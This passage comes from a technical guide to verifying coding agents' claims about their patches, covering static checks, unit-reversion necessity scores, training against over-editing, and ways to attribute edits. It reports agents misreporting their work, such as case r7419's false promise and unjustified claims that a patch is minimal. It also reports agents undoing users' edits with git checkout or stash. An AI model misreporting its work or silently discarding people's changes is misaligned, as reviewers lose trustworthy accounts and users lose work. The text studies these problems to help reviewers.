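Proofs are restricted to small pieces of code, so some tools instead check whether an edit has kept certain visible features. *REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) presents a system in which language models refactor Java files one at a time to remove code smells, patterns such as overly long methods that suggest code will be hard to maintain. The system then uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to look for signs that the edit has damaged the file.

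Waseem and colleagues ran REFINE on 450 files from 15 open-source projects with three models, which gave 1,350 refactored files. REFINE removed between 68% and 73% of the detected code smells, depending on the model. The table shows how often the files passed each check.

| What the refactored file kept | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public method signatures | 93.3% | 86.2% | 94.2% |
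| Exception handling | 95.8% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| Features that frameworks rely on | 94.4% | 90.4% | 93.3% |
| Conditions | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| Critical assertion and failure calls | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| "Complete static preservation proxy" | 88.0% | 81.8% | 90.0% |

A method's signature is its name and the types of its inputs.

Despite its name, the last row can't be the share of files that passed every check. Only 57.1% of files kept their critical assertion and failure calls, so at most 57.1% could have passed everything. Claude Opus 4.8 also scores higher on the "complete" measure than on conditions alone. Waseem and colleagues don't explain how they combined the checks.

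For comparison, the same models also refactored 150 of the files from a direct request, without REFINE's planning and checking. All 450 resulting files kept their critical assertion and failure calls, and 75.1% kept their public signatures, yet none passed the "complete" measure. The measure may depend on records that only REFINE's own process creates.

Even a file that passed every check could behave differently. Suppose a Java method rejects invalid port numbers with this line:

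```java
if (port > 65535) throw new IllegalArgumentException();
```

If a model changes `>` to `>=` in a method that validates port numbers, the method rejects port 65535, which is valid. It still has the same signature, a condition and an exception, so checks that only look for those features would pass. One of REFINE's rules also allows missing code, since it requires a refactored file to keep at least 85% of its methods. A file with 20 methods could lose three and still satisfy the rule.

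Waseem and colleagues state that their checks don't prove equivalence. They didn't compile the refactored files within the projects or run the projects' tests, so we can't tell from the pass rates how many of the files work.

A failed check can be more informative than a pass. Waseem and colleagues recorded 146 cases in which a refactored file had lost public methods, 71 of them from Gemini 3.1 Pro. If another file in the project calls one of those methods, the project will no longer compile. A reviewer can check for such calls by searching for the method's name.

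## Testing "minimal change" by removing each edit

The `parse_port` report also claimed that "the change is minimal". A reviewer can test this by removing part of the edit and checking whether the rest still completes the task. If it does, that part was unnecessary.

### Three meanings of "minimal"

Calling a patch minimal requires a task and an oracle, neither of which is in the diff. The oracle is the procedure that decides whether a version of the code is acceptable, usually a set of tests. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) distinguish three senses of "minimal".

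| Sense | Meaning | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest patch | No acceptable patch has fewer edits | A search through the possible patches |
| 1-minimal patch | If any single edit is removed, the oracle rejects the code | One run of the oracle for each edit |
| Smallest change in behavior | No patch that meets the specification changes the program's behavior less | A written specification and a tool that can reason about it |

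Suppose the developer had asked the agent to treat a blank port as no port, and the oracle is a test that `parse_port(" ")` returns `None`. The agent's edit passes, and so does this one:

```python
def parse_port(s):
    if s.strip() == "":
        return None
    return int(s)
```

This version replaces one line, so its diff marks two lines instead of four, which means the agent's patch is not the smallest. The agent's patch is still 1-minimal, because it consists of a single block of changes, and undoing that block makes the test fail again. Neither patch makes the smallest change in behavior, because both break `parse_port(8080)`, which used to work. Changing the condition to `isinstance(s, str) and s.strip() == ""` would keep that call working but make the line longer.

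Suppose the developer had only asked the agent to tidy the function. The project's existing tests pass on the old code, so they would also pass if someone undid the whole edit, and by that oracle none of it was necessary. Tests of behavior can't show which parts of a refactoring were necessary, because a refactoring is supposed to preserve behavior. The reviewer would need another oracle, such as a limit on the function's length.

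Checking 1-minimality also takes fewer test runs than finding the smallest acceptable patch. A patch with ten separate edits has 1,024 possible combinations of kept and removed edits, and finding the smallest acceptable one could take that many runs. Even then, the search would miss a smaller patch built from different code, like the one-line fix above. Removing the edits one at a time takes ten runs, which is why Goel and colleagues chose 1-minimality.

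### Reverting one unit at a time

Goel and colleagues start with a patch that passes the task's tests and split it into units. A unit is a contiguous block of changed lines in one file, but blocks separated by a single unchanged line count as one unit. A new or deleted file is also one unit. Units are often smaller than the hunks in a diff, because Git joins nearby changes into one hunk when their context lines meet.

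The method then reverts one unit, leaves the others in place and reruns the task's tests. If the tests fail, the unit was needed. If they pass, it was unneeded. After every unit has had its turn, the score is

necessity = needed units ÷ all units

Let *S* be the code with the whole patch and *S* ⊖ *u* the same code with unit *u* reverted. Let *O*(*X*) be 1 if the oracle accepts version *X* and 0 if it doesn't. Unit *u* is needed if *O*(*S* ⊖ *u*) = 0, and the score is the fraction of units that are needed. The score is 1 exactly when the patch is 1-minimal.

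Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a `parse_date` function. An issue reports that `parse_date("")` raises a `ValueError` when it should return `None`, and the task's test checks for `None`. The developer's fix adds two lines. An agent investigates, fixes the problem, and submits a patch with four units.

| Unit | When the agent wrote it | Test result without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
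| A check on the input's type | While investigating | Pass | Unneeded |
| A debugging log message | While investigating | Pass | Unneeded |
| The fix for the empty string | While fixing | Fail | Needed |
| A renamed local variable | During a final pass | Pass | Unneeded |

One unit of four is needed, so the score is 1/4. An agent that called this patch minimal would be wrong by this oracle. But "unneeded" here means only that one test passes without the unit. The test can't show whether the type check is useful elsewhere, and a maintainer who has seen other code pass the wrong type to `parse_date` might want to keep it.

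Reverting units one at a time can also mislead, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an agent renames a variable in two separate blocks. Undoing either block leaves the code using an undefined name, so the tests fail and both blocks count as needed, although undoing both would do no harm. The opposite error occurs when an agent fixes an empty-string bug by adding two checks, each of which is enough on its own. The tests still pass when either check is removed, so both count as unneeded, but removing both brings the bug back.

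A reviewer can run the same test by hand on a copy of the project. The command `git restore --patch --source=<base version>` shows each hunk in turn and lets the reviewer choose whether to undo it.

### Agents' patches and developers' patches

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, all run in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. The researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Of these patches, 6,728 are for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real Python problems on which Wang and colleagues had tested PatchDiff. The other 932 are for DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five languages. Because developers also write code that no test requires, Goel and colleagues graded the developers' own patches in the same way.

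On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines outside test files as the developers did. For code alone, without documentation, configuration or comments, the ratio was 0.86. With test files included, it was 2.33, but that figure is inflated because it counts the agents' tests and not the developers', which the benchmark stores separately.

Whether added tests count against a claim of minimality depends on what the user wanted. The agents' tests often had some value. When Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in patched code, these tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the tests already in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. SWE-bench replaces test files before it grades a patch, so removing a test can't change the result, and Goel and colleagues left tests out of their main measure.

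That measure is the necessity score for code units alone. On SWE-bench Verified, the agents averaged 0.887 and the developers 0.864. Eleven of the 18 models scored significantly higher than the developers, four showed no significant difference, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, scored significantly lower. On DeepSWE, the agents averaged 0.797 and the developers 0.785.

These per-patch averages make patches look leaner than a count of code units would. A patch with only one code unit automatically scores 1, because reverting that unit restores the broken program, and half of the developers' patches have only one. For patches with two or more code units, the developers averaged 0.729 and the agents about 0.75. When units are counted instead of patches, 33% of the developers' code units and about 26% of the agents' were unnecessary for passing the tests.

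Models that solve more tasks don't tend to leave less unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified, 80.6% and 81.4%, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code units per task and Gemini left 1.23. Across all 18 models, the correlation between solving tasks and writing necessary code was close to zero. On DeepSWE it was −0.59, so the models that solved more of the long tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

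Goel and colleagues also used the trajectories to find the step at which the agent wrote each code unit. The `parse_date` patch is unusual, because agents nearly always clean up after debugging. On SWE-bench Verified, agents wrote only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code units while exploring or testing an idea. They wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix, so a reviewer who looks only for leftover log messages will miss most of it.

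### How the oracle changes the result

PatchDiff showed that a benchmark's tests miss some differences in behavior, so some "unneeded" units may do useful work that no test checks. To find such units, Goel and colleagues built a stronger oracle based on differential testing. For each code unit that the tests didn't require, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short scripts that call the changed code. They gave the model the issue and the effect of reverting the unit, but not the benchmark's tests or the developer's fix. They then ran each script on the agent's full patch, the patch without the unit, and the developer's version.

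If the developer's version behaved like the full patch, the unit counted as needed after all. The table shows the results for the 3,559 agent-written units that Goel and colleagues could check this way.

| Result of the scripts | Units | Share | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's version behaved like the full patch | 1,263 | 35.5% | Needed |
| Developer's version behaved like the patch without the unit | 1,586 | 44.6% | Unneeded |
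| Mixed results, or the developer's version matched neither | 302 | 8.5% | Unneeded |
| Removing the unit made no difference to the results | 408 | 11.5% | Unneeded |

The last row contains the harmless extras, such as duplicate checks. In the other 89% of cases, the unit changed what the program did, for example by raising an error on a nearby input or suppressing one. A reviewer therefore can't skip a hunk just because the tests pass without it. The exact share depends on which model writes the scripts. On 388 units that both models examined, Claude Opus 5.5 found a behavior change in 81% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 89%.

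The stronger oracle also reversed the result of the comparison between agents and developers. The table gives the average necessity of their code under this oracle and two others.

| A unit counts as needed if | Agents | Developers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 points |
| The tests fail without it, or the developer's version makes the same change in behavior | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 points |
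| The tests fail without it, or the scripts show any change in behavior | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 points |

Eleven of the models write leaner code than developers when judged by the benchmark's tests, but under the stronger oracle, 12 write more unneeded code than developers and none write less.

The stronger oracle favors developers by design. If a developer's unit changes behavior, it counts as needed because the developer's version makes the same change. An agent's behavior-changing unit counts as needed only if the agent made the same choice as the developer. The rule in the last row removes this advantage, but it also accepts changes that nobody asked for. All three rules were applied to the same patches, and none of them is neutral.

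An agent's claim that its change is minimal is therefore incomplete until the agent names an oracle. A reviewer can check the claim "Each of the three hunks is needed for `test_blank_port` to pass" in three test runs. "Minimal" alone could mean this, or it could mean that the agent did only what a careful developer would have done, which no test run can settle.

We also do not know how well either oracle matches a reviewer's judgment, because Goel and colleagues have not had people label the units. They did check whether unneeded units tended to fall outside the functions that the developer had edited. The test-based verdict predicted whether a unit fell outside those functions with a score of 0.718, where guessing scores 0.5, while the size of the unit scored 0.478. The result for size is a good reason not to judge a claim of minimality by counting lines.

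### Can agents remove their own excess?

A user could also ask the agent to defend its patch. Goel and colleagues showed models the issue and the final diff, and told them to justify every hunk and drop any they couldn't justify. The model that wrote the patch usually did the audit, but closely related models replaced a few that were unavailable.

Goel and colleagues pruned patches automatically. Their procedure removed each code unit in turn and left it out if the tests the agent had run during its work and the project's existing tests still passed. An agent has access to both sets of tests during ordinary work, unlike the benchmark's hidden tests. The researchers then used the stronger oracle to determine which of the removed units were actually unnecessary.

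| | Agent justifies each hunk | Pruning with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Code units removed | 1,238 | 863 |
| Share of removed units that were unneeded (precision) | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Share of unneeded units removed (recall) | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Patches that still solved the task | 98.2% | 89.1% |

The two columns cover different patches, because pruning works only if the agent left a test command that someone can rerun reliably.

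The models could partly tell which units were excessive. They dropped 40.5% of the units that changed behavior in a way the developer's version didn't, compared with 2.6% of the units that the tests needed. But they kept most of the excess. About 17% of the code units were unneeded before the audit, and about 12% of the units the models kept were unneeded. If an agent says it has reviewed its diff and every hunk is necessary, a reviewer should be only slightly more confident than before.

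Pruning found nearly twice as large a share of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed. Most of these mistakes involved behavior that neither the agent's tests nor the project's tests covered. The 89.1% in the table also understates the risk, because pruning never removes a patch's last code unit and so couldn't alter the 1,468 of 2,495 patches that had only one. About a quarter of the other 1,027 patches stopped working.

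Combining the two methods is safer. When Goel and colleagues removed only the units that both the audit and the tests had rejected, 98.3% of patches still solved the task, but this removed only 27.1% of the unneeded code. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed achieved little, because it had already written most of the unneeded code.

### Small repairs with a known fix

Goel and colleagues couldn't measure how far a patch was from the smallest possible one, because nobody knows the smallest fix for a real bug in a large project. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) avoided this problem in *When Models Edit Too Much* by creating the bugs themselves. They took 400 short, working Python functions, made one or two tiny changes to each that caused the tests to fail, and asked models to repair them. Undoing those changes is a known small fix, and in half the cases it means changing a single token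 (a word or symbol of code).

To measure over-editing, which means changing more code than the task needs, Zhu and colleagues compare two distances. Let *d* be the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one version into another, divided by the length of the longer version. If *C* is the broken function, *G* the known fix and *M* the model's repair, then

excess = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

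Suppose a broken function has 80 tokens and the known fix replaces one, so its distance is 0.0125. If a model replaces 20 tokens, its distance is 0.25 and the excess is about 0.24.

In one case, the bug was an off-by-one error that a one-line change fixes. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code to handle missing values. Both repairs pass all five tests.

A large excess usually means that some of the edit was unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues inspected 100 of the largest passing repairs and found unnecessary edits in 82.3% of those they could judge. The rest were valid fixes that took a different approach. The known fix isn't always the smallest, since one trained model sometimes produced correct repairs that changed fewer tokens.

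#### Asking for a small change

Zhu and colleagues asked each model to fix and complete the function, with and without the added instruction "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The instruction lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, and the excess fell in all 50 combinations of model and settings. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points.

Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, are less hopeful about prompts. All 28 systems they examined from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard wrote larger successful patches than the developers did, and the median system's patches had 121.78% more changed lines. Systems explicitly told to keep patches small exceeded the developers by 208.83% on average, compared with 191.39% for systems with no such instruction and 49.65% for those whose prompts only hinted at small patches.

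These averages don't show that the instruction fails, because the systems also differ in their models and workflows. For example, systems that revise their patches repeatedly write much larger ones. A developer may also add such an instruction because a system's patches are too large. Luo and colleagues count test files and scripts for reproducing bugs as well, and at least 79% of the successful patches from the four most verbose systems contained such files.

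Zhu and colleagues have the stronger design because they changed only the prompt, but their test functions averaged about ten lines. Asking an agent for a small change is reasonable, but we can't infer from either study how much difference this makes in a large project.

Asking a model to shrink a finished patch is riskier. Luo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite patches from four systems to make them more concise. The patches got shorter, but each system then failed 29 to 44 tasks it had previously solved. A smaller model they trained for this job did better. It cut the average excess in changed lines from 242.14% to 4.24%, and in almost every setting the systems solved at least as many tasks as before.

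### Training models to make smaller edits

Some researchers, including Zhu and colleagues, have trained models to edit less instead of relying on prompts. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *PAFT*, and Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did it in *QiMeng-PRepair*. The *PAFT* team is not the Yang team that studied work reports. All three teams trained small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) to repair single functions or files. They measured the models' edits but not what the models would claim about them.

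| | Measure of edit size | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The excess in changed tokens defined above | A reward for passing the tests, reduced by the excess |
| Yang and colleagues (PAFT) | Number of changed characters, and the share of the repaired program's lines that were already there | Examples of correct fixes, with extra weight on the code that a fix leaves alone |
| Ke and colleagues | Changed lines divided by the length of the broken program | A reward for passing the tests, reduced for larger edits once enough repairs pass |

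#### A reward that subtracts the excess

Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A repair that fails the tests gets a reward of −0.2, and one that passes gets 0.1 minus its excess. A passing repair with an excess of 0.05 gets 0.05, while one with an excess of 0.4 gets −0.3, less than a failing repair gets.

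They tested the trained model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, on kinds of bugs it hadn't seen in training. With a reward for correctness alone, 73.5% of its repairs passed and the average excess was 0.189. With the full reward, 78.2% passed and the excess fell to 0.050. The model's score on a general coding test barely changed, from 32.6% before training to 33.2% after.

After training on examples of small fixes, the model repaired 93.2% of bugs of the kinds it had seen before but only 45.8% of bugs of new kinds, and its score on the general coding test fell to 17.7%. Its repairs of new kinds of bugs that passed had almost no excess editing, so a reader who saw only the edit sizes would have judged it the best model.

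Zhu and colleagues also tested models trained with the full reward on real bugs from Java projects. For the model with 4 billion parameters, the excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 and the share of bugs fixed fell from 7.4% to 7.0%. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074 and the share fixed fell from 14.9% to 14.5%. The share fixed fell only slightly for both models, but it was already low.

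#### Extra weight on unchanged code

Most of a corrected program is usually identical to the broken one. PAFT's training method lines up the two versions and finds the tokens they share. When the model learns to produce the corrected program, a mistake on a shared token counts twice as much as a mistake on a changed one. The training loss, which measures the model's errors, is

loss = Σ *w*ₜ ℓₜ ÷ Σ *w*ₜ

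Here ℓₜ is the error on token *t*, and *w*ₜ is 2 for a shared token and 1 for any other. This teaches the model to copy code unless a change is needed. Training starts with the examples that need the smallest edits.

Yang and colleagues give an example from a Java project in which a loop should skip one item but stops completely. The fix is to replace `break` with `continue`. The original model rewrote the surrounding condition and failed the tests. After ordinary training on the same examples, the model fixed the bug but added an unnecessary check for missing values. The PAFT model only replaced `break` with `continue`.

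On real Java bugs, PAFT led to smaller repairs and more correct ones. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 10.1% of first attempts passed the tests, compared with 6.1% after ordinary training, and the average passing repair changed 80.7 characters instead of 93.5. The average edit sizes cover only the bugs that each model managed to fix, so part of the difference may come from the models fixing different bugs. Adding the phrase "with the minimal change" to the untrained model's prompt raised its passing rate from 5.8% to 8.3%, but the average edit stayed about as large, at 148.6 characters compared with 142.9 without the phrase.

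When Yang and colleagues raised the weight on copying shared tokens from 2 to 4, the share of passing repairs fell to 8.2% and the average edit grew to 106.9 characters. They suggest that the model then learned too little about the tokens it had to change.

#### Penalizing size once the repairs work

Ke and colleagues first found that rewarding correctness alone made over-editing worse. As training went on, the models repaired more programs but rewrote more of each one, until the edits amounted to over 60% of the original number of lines. This is a good reason to expect large edits from models trained only to pass tests.

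Their own reward gives 0 for a failed repair and up to 1 for a correct one. The model generates a group of repairs for each broken program, and if enough of them pass, the larger edits in the group lose some of their reward. The model can therefore make large edits without penalty while it is still learning to fix a program. *CROCODIL* (2026) describes a simpler method, which multiplies a score for similarity to the original code by a score for completing the task, so leaving the code unchanged earns little if the task isn't done.

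Ke and colleagues count a repair as precise if it passes the tests and its edit is no larger than a reference fix. They also report results with looser limits of 1.5 and 2 times the reference. Suppose the reference fix for `parse_port` replaces one line of four, for a size of 0.25. The agent's version replaces one line and deletes two, for a size of 0.75. That is three times the reference, so it exceeds even the loosest limit.

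The following figures are shares of first attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on Python functions and on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

| | Python: passes | Python: passes and is precise | Verilog: passes | Verilog: passes and is precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness alone | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward with a penalty for size | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

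The penalty did not reduce this model's success on first attempts, but it did reduce the success of a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, over several attempts. Before training, the smaller model fixed 53.8% of the Python functions on the first try and 86.5% within ten. After training with the penalty, it fixed 79.1% on the first try but only 81.1% within ten, probably because its attempts had become more alike. When trained with a reward for correctness alone, it fixed 88.4% within ten tries.

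## What "only touched the parser" claims beyond file names

The claim "I only touched the parser" in the `parse_port` report can mean at least three things. Only the parser's files differ, the agent edited nothing else, or nothing outside the parser behaves differently. One edit can make some of these true and others false, and a reviewer needs different evidence for each. A small diff isn't enough to verify the claim, since even a one-line edit can change how the rest of a program behaves.

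### Which files belong to the parser

A diff lists file paths, but "the parser" is a name for part of a program. To compare the two, a reviewer needs a map from components to paths. For the example project, it might look like this:

```
parser    config/parser.py  config/grammar/
server    server.py
tests     tests/
```

To make such a map, a reviewer can start with the file that defines the functions the user has in mind and add the files that only this file imports. Some projects already have a rough map in a `CODEOWNERS` file, which GitHub uses to request reviews from the people responsible for particular paths. This command, run from the project's top folder, then lists the changed files outside the parser:

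```
git diff --name-only <base version> -- . ':(exclude)config/parser.py' ':(exclude)config/grammar'
```

If it prints nothing, and no untracked or ignored file has changed either, then only the parser's files differ.

People can reasonably disagree about the map, and simple rules classify some files oddly. Goel and colleagues needed a map to sort more than 56,000 blocks of changes into code, tests, documentation and configuration. Their rules treat any file in a folder called `test` as a test, and most remaining files that end in `.txt`, `.rst` or `.md` as documentation. Applied literally, the rules would classify `requirements.txt`, where many Python projects list the packages they need, as documentation, and the files in `django/test`, which contains code that other projects import, as tests. Such cases probably matter little in an average over thousands of patches, but one of them can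 decide whether a particular claim is true.

Generated files often cause disputes. Suppose a tool generates `build/tables.py` from a file of rules in `config/grammar/`. The agent changes one rule and reruns the tool, which rewrites 3,000 lines outside the parser's folders. Most developers would probably still accept "I only touched the parser". A reviewer can check that the agent didn't edit the generated file by hand by running the same version of the tool on the new rules and comparing the output with the agent's file. If the agent used a newer version of the tool than the one that generated the old file, the new file may also contain changes unrelated to the rule.

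Shared helper functions cause trouble whether they are inside or outside the map. Suppose the parser and the login form both use `strip_quotes` from `utils/text.py`. An agent that fixes a parsing bug in this function has edited a file outside the map. If `strip_quotes` were in `config/parser.py` and the login form imported it from there, the same fix would stay inside the map but affect the login form just as much.

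A reviewer who decides which files count as "the parser" after reading the diff can nearly always make the claim match it. It is safer to name the paths when assigning the task, for example "edit only files under `config/`", because comparing the changed files with those paths gives a clear yes or no.

### Who made the other edits

Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy `parse_port` and changes a log message in `server.py` while the agent works. The final diff lists both the parser file and `server.py`. If the agent says it "only touched the parser" and means that it edited nothing else itself, its claim is true, but the diff seems to contradict it.

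Shared workspaces like this are common. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found repository changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions. In the same dataset, Baumann and colleagues found that the developer wrote all the committed code in 25.0% of sessions and that the developer and the agent each wrote some in another 33.9%, for a similar total of 58.9%. If the two studies are counting the same thing, the 59.0% includes code that developers wrote before or after the agent was working, as well as edits they made during its task.

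A shared workspace can also make a false claim look true. Suppose the developer edits `server.py` without committing, and the agent then runs `git checkout server.py`, which restores the committed version. The agent has erased the developer's edits, but a diff against the last commit doesn't list `server.py`.

An experiment by Tan and colleagues shows that agents undo their users' edits. They gave nine models 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When an agent reached the important code, the test system inserted a small, plausible but wrong edit, up to three times per task, with a message from a simulated user who believed the edit was right. The models' average solve rate was 7.7 percentage points lower than when they worked alone, with losses ranging from 1.3 points for GPT 5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B.

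Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 1.8 points. It typically removed the user's edit with `git checkout` or `git stash` and rewrote the code. That was right here because the edits were wrong by design, but an agent that does this habitually could also remove a correct edit. Its report should mention the removal in either case.

Other agents kept the bad code. Tan and colleagues examined 526 runs in which a model failed after the simulated user's edits, though it had solved the same task alone. In 63.3% of them, the conflicting behavior the user had added was still active at the end. A reviewer who read only the final diff would probably blame the agent for the simulated user's lines.

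The presence of someone else's edits didn't cause the loss by itself. When Tan and colleagues inserted small edits that were a step toward the solution, the average result for seven models changed by only 0.1 points. They measured whether the agents solved the tasks, not whether they correctly reported who had changed what. *SWE-Touch* also covers only edits that the user announces or makes in code the agent is working on. *SWE-Shift* (2026) extends this kind of test to cases where the agent has to preserve another person's valid change.

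#### Snapshots around each turn

One remedy is to save the state of the files before and after each of the agent's turns, the stretches of work between two user messages. In the example with the log message, the snapshots might give this result:

| Period | Changed file | Probable author |
|---|---|---|
| During the agent's first turn | `config/parser.py` | Agent |
| Between the turns | `server.py` | Developer |
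| During the agent's second turn | `config/parser.py` | Agent |

A single diff from start to finish would list the two files without separating them. The snapshots also show a discarded edit, because the developer's lines are present before the agent's turn and gone after it.

Git can save such a snapshot without creating a commit. If the environment variable `GIT_INDEX_FILE` points to a temporary file, running `git add -A` and then `git write-tree` stores the current files and prints an identifier for the snapshot. This leaves the developer's staged changes intact. `git diff` can then compare any two snapshots by their identifiers. The snapshots still omit ignored files, so a reviewer who needs those has to copy the folder.

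Snapshots show when files changed, but not who changed them. If the developer types while the agent is working, both sets of changes fall in the agent's turn. This is unlikely in most turns because they are short. Baumann and colleagues found that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and that 90% lasted less than a minute and a half. But one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, which is long enough for a developer to edit other files. The agent's own changes can also fall outside its turn if it starts a background program that keeps writing files after the turn ends.

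Giving the agent its own copy of the project avoids most of these problems. `git worktree add` creates a second working folder for the same repository, so the agent can work there while the developer uses the first. Someone then has to combine the two sets of changes, but each set has a known author.

#### Replaying the agent's edits

The agent's log provides another way to separate the edits. Goel and colleagues used it to find which step of a session had written each line of a patch. They applied the logged edits to the original files in order and, after each edit, recorded which step had last written each line or deleted it. This is called line-by-line blame, after the Git command that shows which commit last changed each line of a file.

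If the replayed files match the final ones exactly, the log accounts for every change. They matched for 96.7% of the trajectories on SWE-bench Verified. Goel and colleagues excluded the rest because they wanted to study edits whose origin they knew.

Mismatches between the replayed files and the real ones help check a claim about who edited what. Suppose replaying the logged edits reproduces `config/parser.py` but leaves `server.py` in its original state, while the real `server.py` has a new log message. The developer, a formatter or an unlogged command must have added that message.

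Shell commands are the main difficulty. An agent can change a file with a text-editing command such as `sed`, and the log then contains the command but not the resulting lines. Shell commands make up more than 45% of the agents' tool calls in SWE-chat, though many of them only read files. When Goel and colleagues found that a shell command had written a file, they reconstructed its contents by working backward from the final version through the later edits. When this failed, they treated the lines' origin as unknown. On DeepSWE, the set of longer tasks, 33.4% of patches had at least one block of unknown origin, and these blocks made up 14.9% of all blocks.

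Working backward would also be riskier if a developer were editing in the same workspace. The method assumes that any change the log doesn't explain came from the agent's command, so it could attribute the developer's changes to the agent. The assumption is reasonable on a benchmark where the agent works alone.

The log must also include every agent that worked on the task. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent delegated at least one task to a subagent, another agent that it starts and instructs. If a subagent edits `server.py`, the main agent's log may not contain that edit, but most users would still call "I only touched the parser" false.

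### Code that calls the parser

The example project also contains `server.py`. Suppose that neither the agent nor the developer has edited it:

```python
def start():
    port = parse_port(os.environ.get("PORT", "")) or 8080
    listen(port)
```

The server reads its port from `PORT`, an environment variable, which is a setting that the operating system passes to a program. If `PORT` isn't set, `parse_port` receives an empty string and returns `None`, and `or 8080` supplies the default. The agent's edit has this effect:

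| Value of `PORT` | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Not set | Starts on port 8080 | Starts on port 8080 |
| `80` | Starts on port 80 | Starts on port 80 |
| Only spaces | Stops with a `ValueError` | Starts on port 8080 |

Environment variables are always text, so `start` can pass only one kind of input that exposed differences between the two versions, strings of spaces. It can't pass the integer or the `None`.

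The difference may matter to whoever runs the server. Someone who left `PORT` blank by mistake used to find out immediately. Now the server starts on a port nobody chose, and if other machines expect it on a different one, the first sign of trouble may be that no requests arrive. The claim that nothing outside the parser behaves differently is therefore false.

An edit can also affect less than the agent claims. In case r7419 from the study of work reports by Yang and colleagues, an agent increased the default query limit of a service from 100 to 20,000. Its report promised that a fresh search would now show every finding rated high or critical. The following simplified code, which is not from the project, shows why this didn't work:

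```python
def search(query, page_size=20000):    # the agent changed this from 100
    ...

results = search(query, page_size=100)    # unedited code in the interface
```

A default applies only when the caller leaves the value out. The interface passed its own limit of 100 for both ordinary searches and refreshes, so the new default had no effect on either. The diff would have confirmed that the agent raised the default, but a reviewer had to read the code that called the service to see that the user would get no more results than before.

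### Change impact analysis

Reading the callers by hand works for one function in a small project. Change impact analysis does the search automatically, by looking for code that a change may affect. For `parse_port`, it has five steps:

1. Find the changed functions. The tool matches the line numbers in the diff with the syntax tree of the file and finds that every changed line is inside `parse_port`.
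2. Build the call graph. The tool reads each file, finds the function calls, and uses the imports to work out which function each call refers to.
3. Follow the callers backward. `start` calls `parse_port`, and `main` calls `start`. The search continues until it finds no new callers.
4. Select the tests. Any test that appears among the callers can reach the changed code, and the others can be skipped.
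5. Run the selected tests on both versions.

Suppose the project has four tests. The relevant part of the call graph is:

```
test_empty         ->  parse_port
test_eighty        ->  parse_port
main               ->  start  ->  parse_port
test_default_port  ->  start  ->  parse_port
test_login         ->  check_password
```

The tool reports `start` and `main` as possibly affected and selects every test except `test_login`. All three selected tests pass on both versions, because `test_default_port` leaves `PORT` unset and none of them uses a string of spaces. The analysis points the reviewer to the right function, but someone still has to think of testing a blank `PORT` or have a tool generate that input.

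Test selection saves time only if a change reaches few tests. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026) describes an earlier tool for Java, Chianti, which finds the tests that a set of changes may affect. In Chianti's evaluation on the program Daikon, an average of 52% of the unit tests were affected, so skipping the rest would have roughly halved the number of tests run.

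#### Dependencies that the call graph misses

A call graph contains only the calls that the tool can recognize in the source code. Suppose the project reads its settings in a loop:

```python
value = getattr(parser, "parse_" + name)(text)
```

When `name` is `"port"`, this line calls `parse_port` without containing the text `parse_port`. A simple call graph would miss this call, and so would a search for the function's name. Recording calls while the tests run, as PatchDiff does, would catch it if some test used this setting.

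Configuration files create similar gaps. A configuration file may name the function that a program should load as a plugin, and a tool that reads only Python will miss that reference. A deployment script in another repository may also set `PORT`. The call graph leads to `start` but can't show that one customer's script sets `PORT` to a space.

Data formats matter particularly for a parser because it often reads files saved long ago. If an agent makes the parser stricter, old settings files may stop loading, and a call graph doesn't list those files. Output formats also matter. If the server writes its port to a status file that a separate monitoring program reads, the monitoring program depends on the server even though neither calls the other. To check such a dependency, a reviewer can run the old and new versions of the parser on a collection of real files.

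The analysis also raises false alarms because it lists every caller, even those the change can't affect. For example, it would list a function that always calls `parse_port("9000")`, even though that function gets the same result from both versions. In case r7419, a call graph would similarly list the interface's search code as possibly affected by the new default. A reviewer who followed up this false alarm would find the limit of 100 and learn that the agent's claim was wrong. But if the interface reaches the service over a network, an ordinary call graph might not connect them at all.

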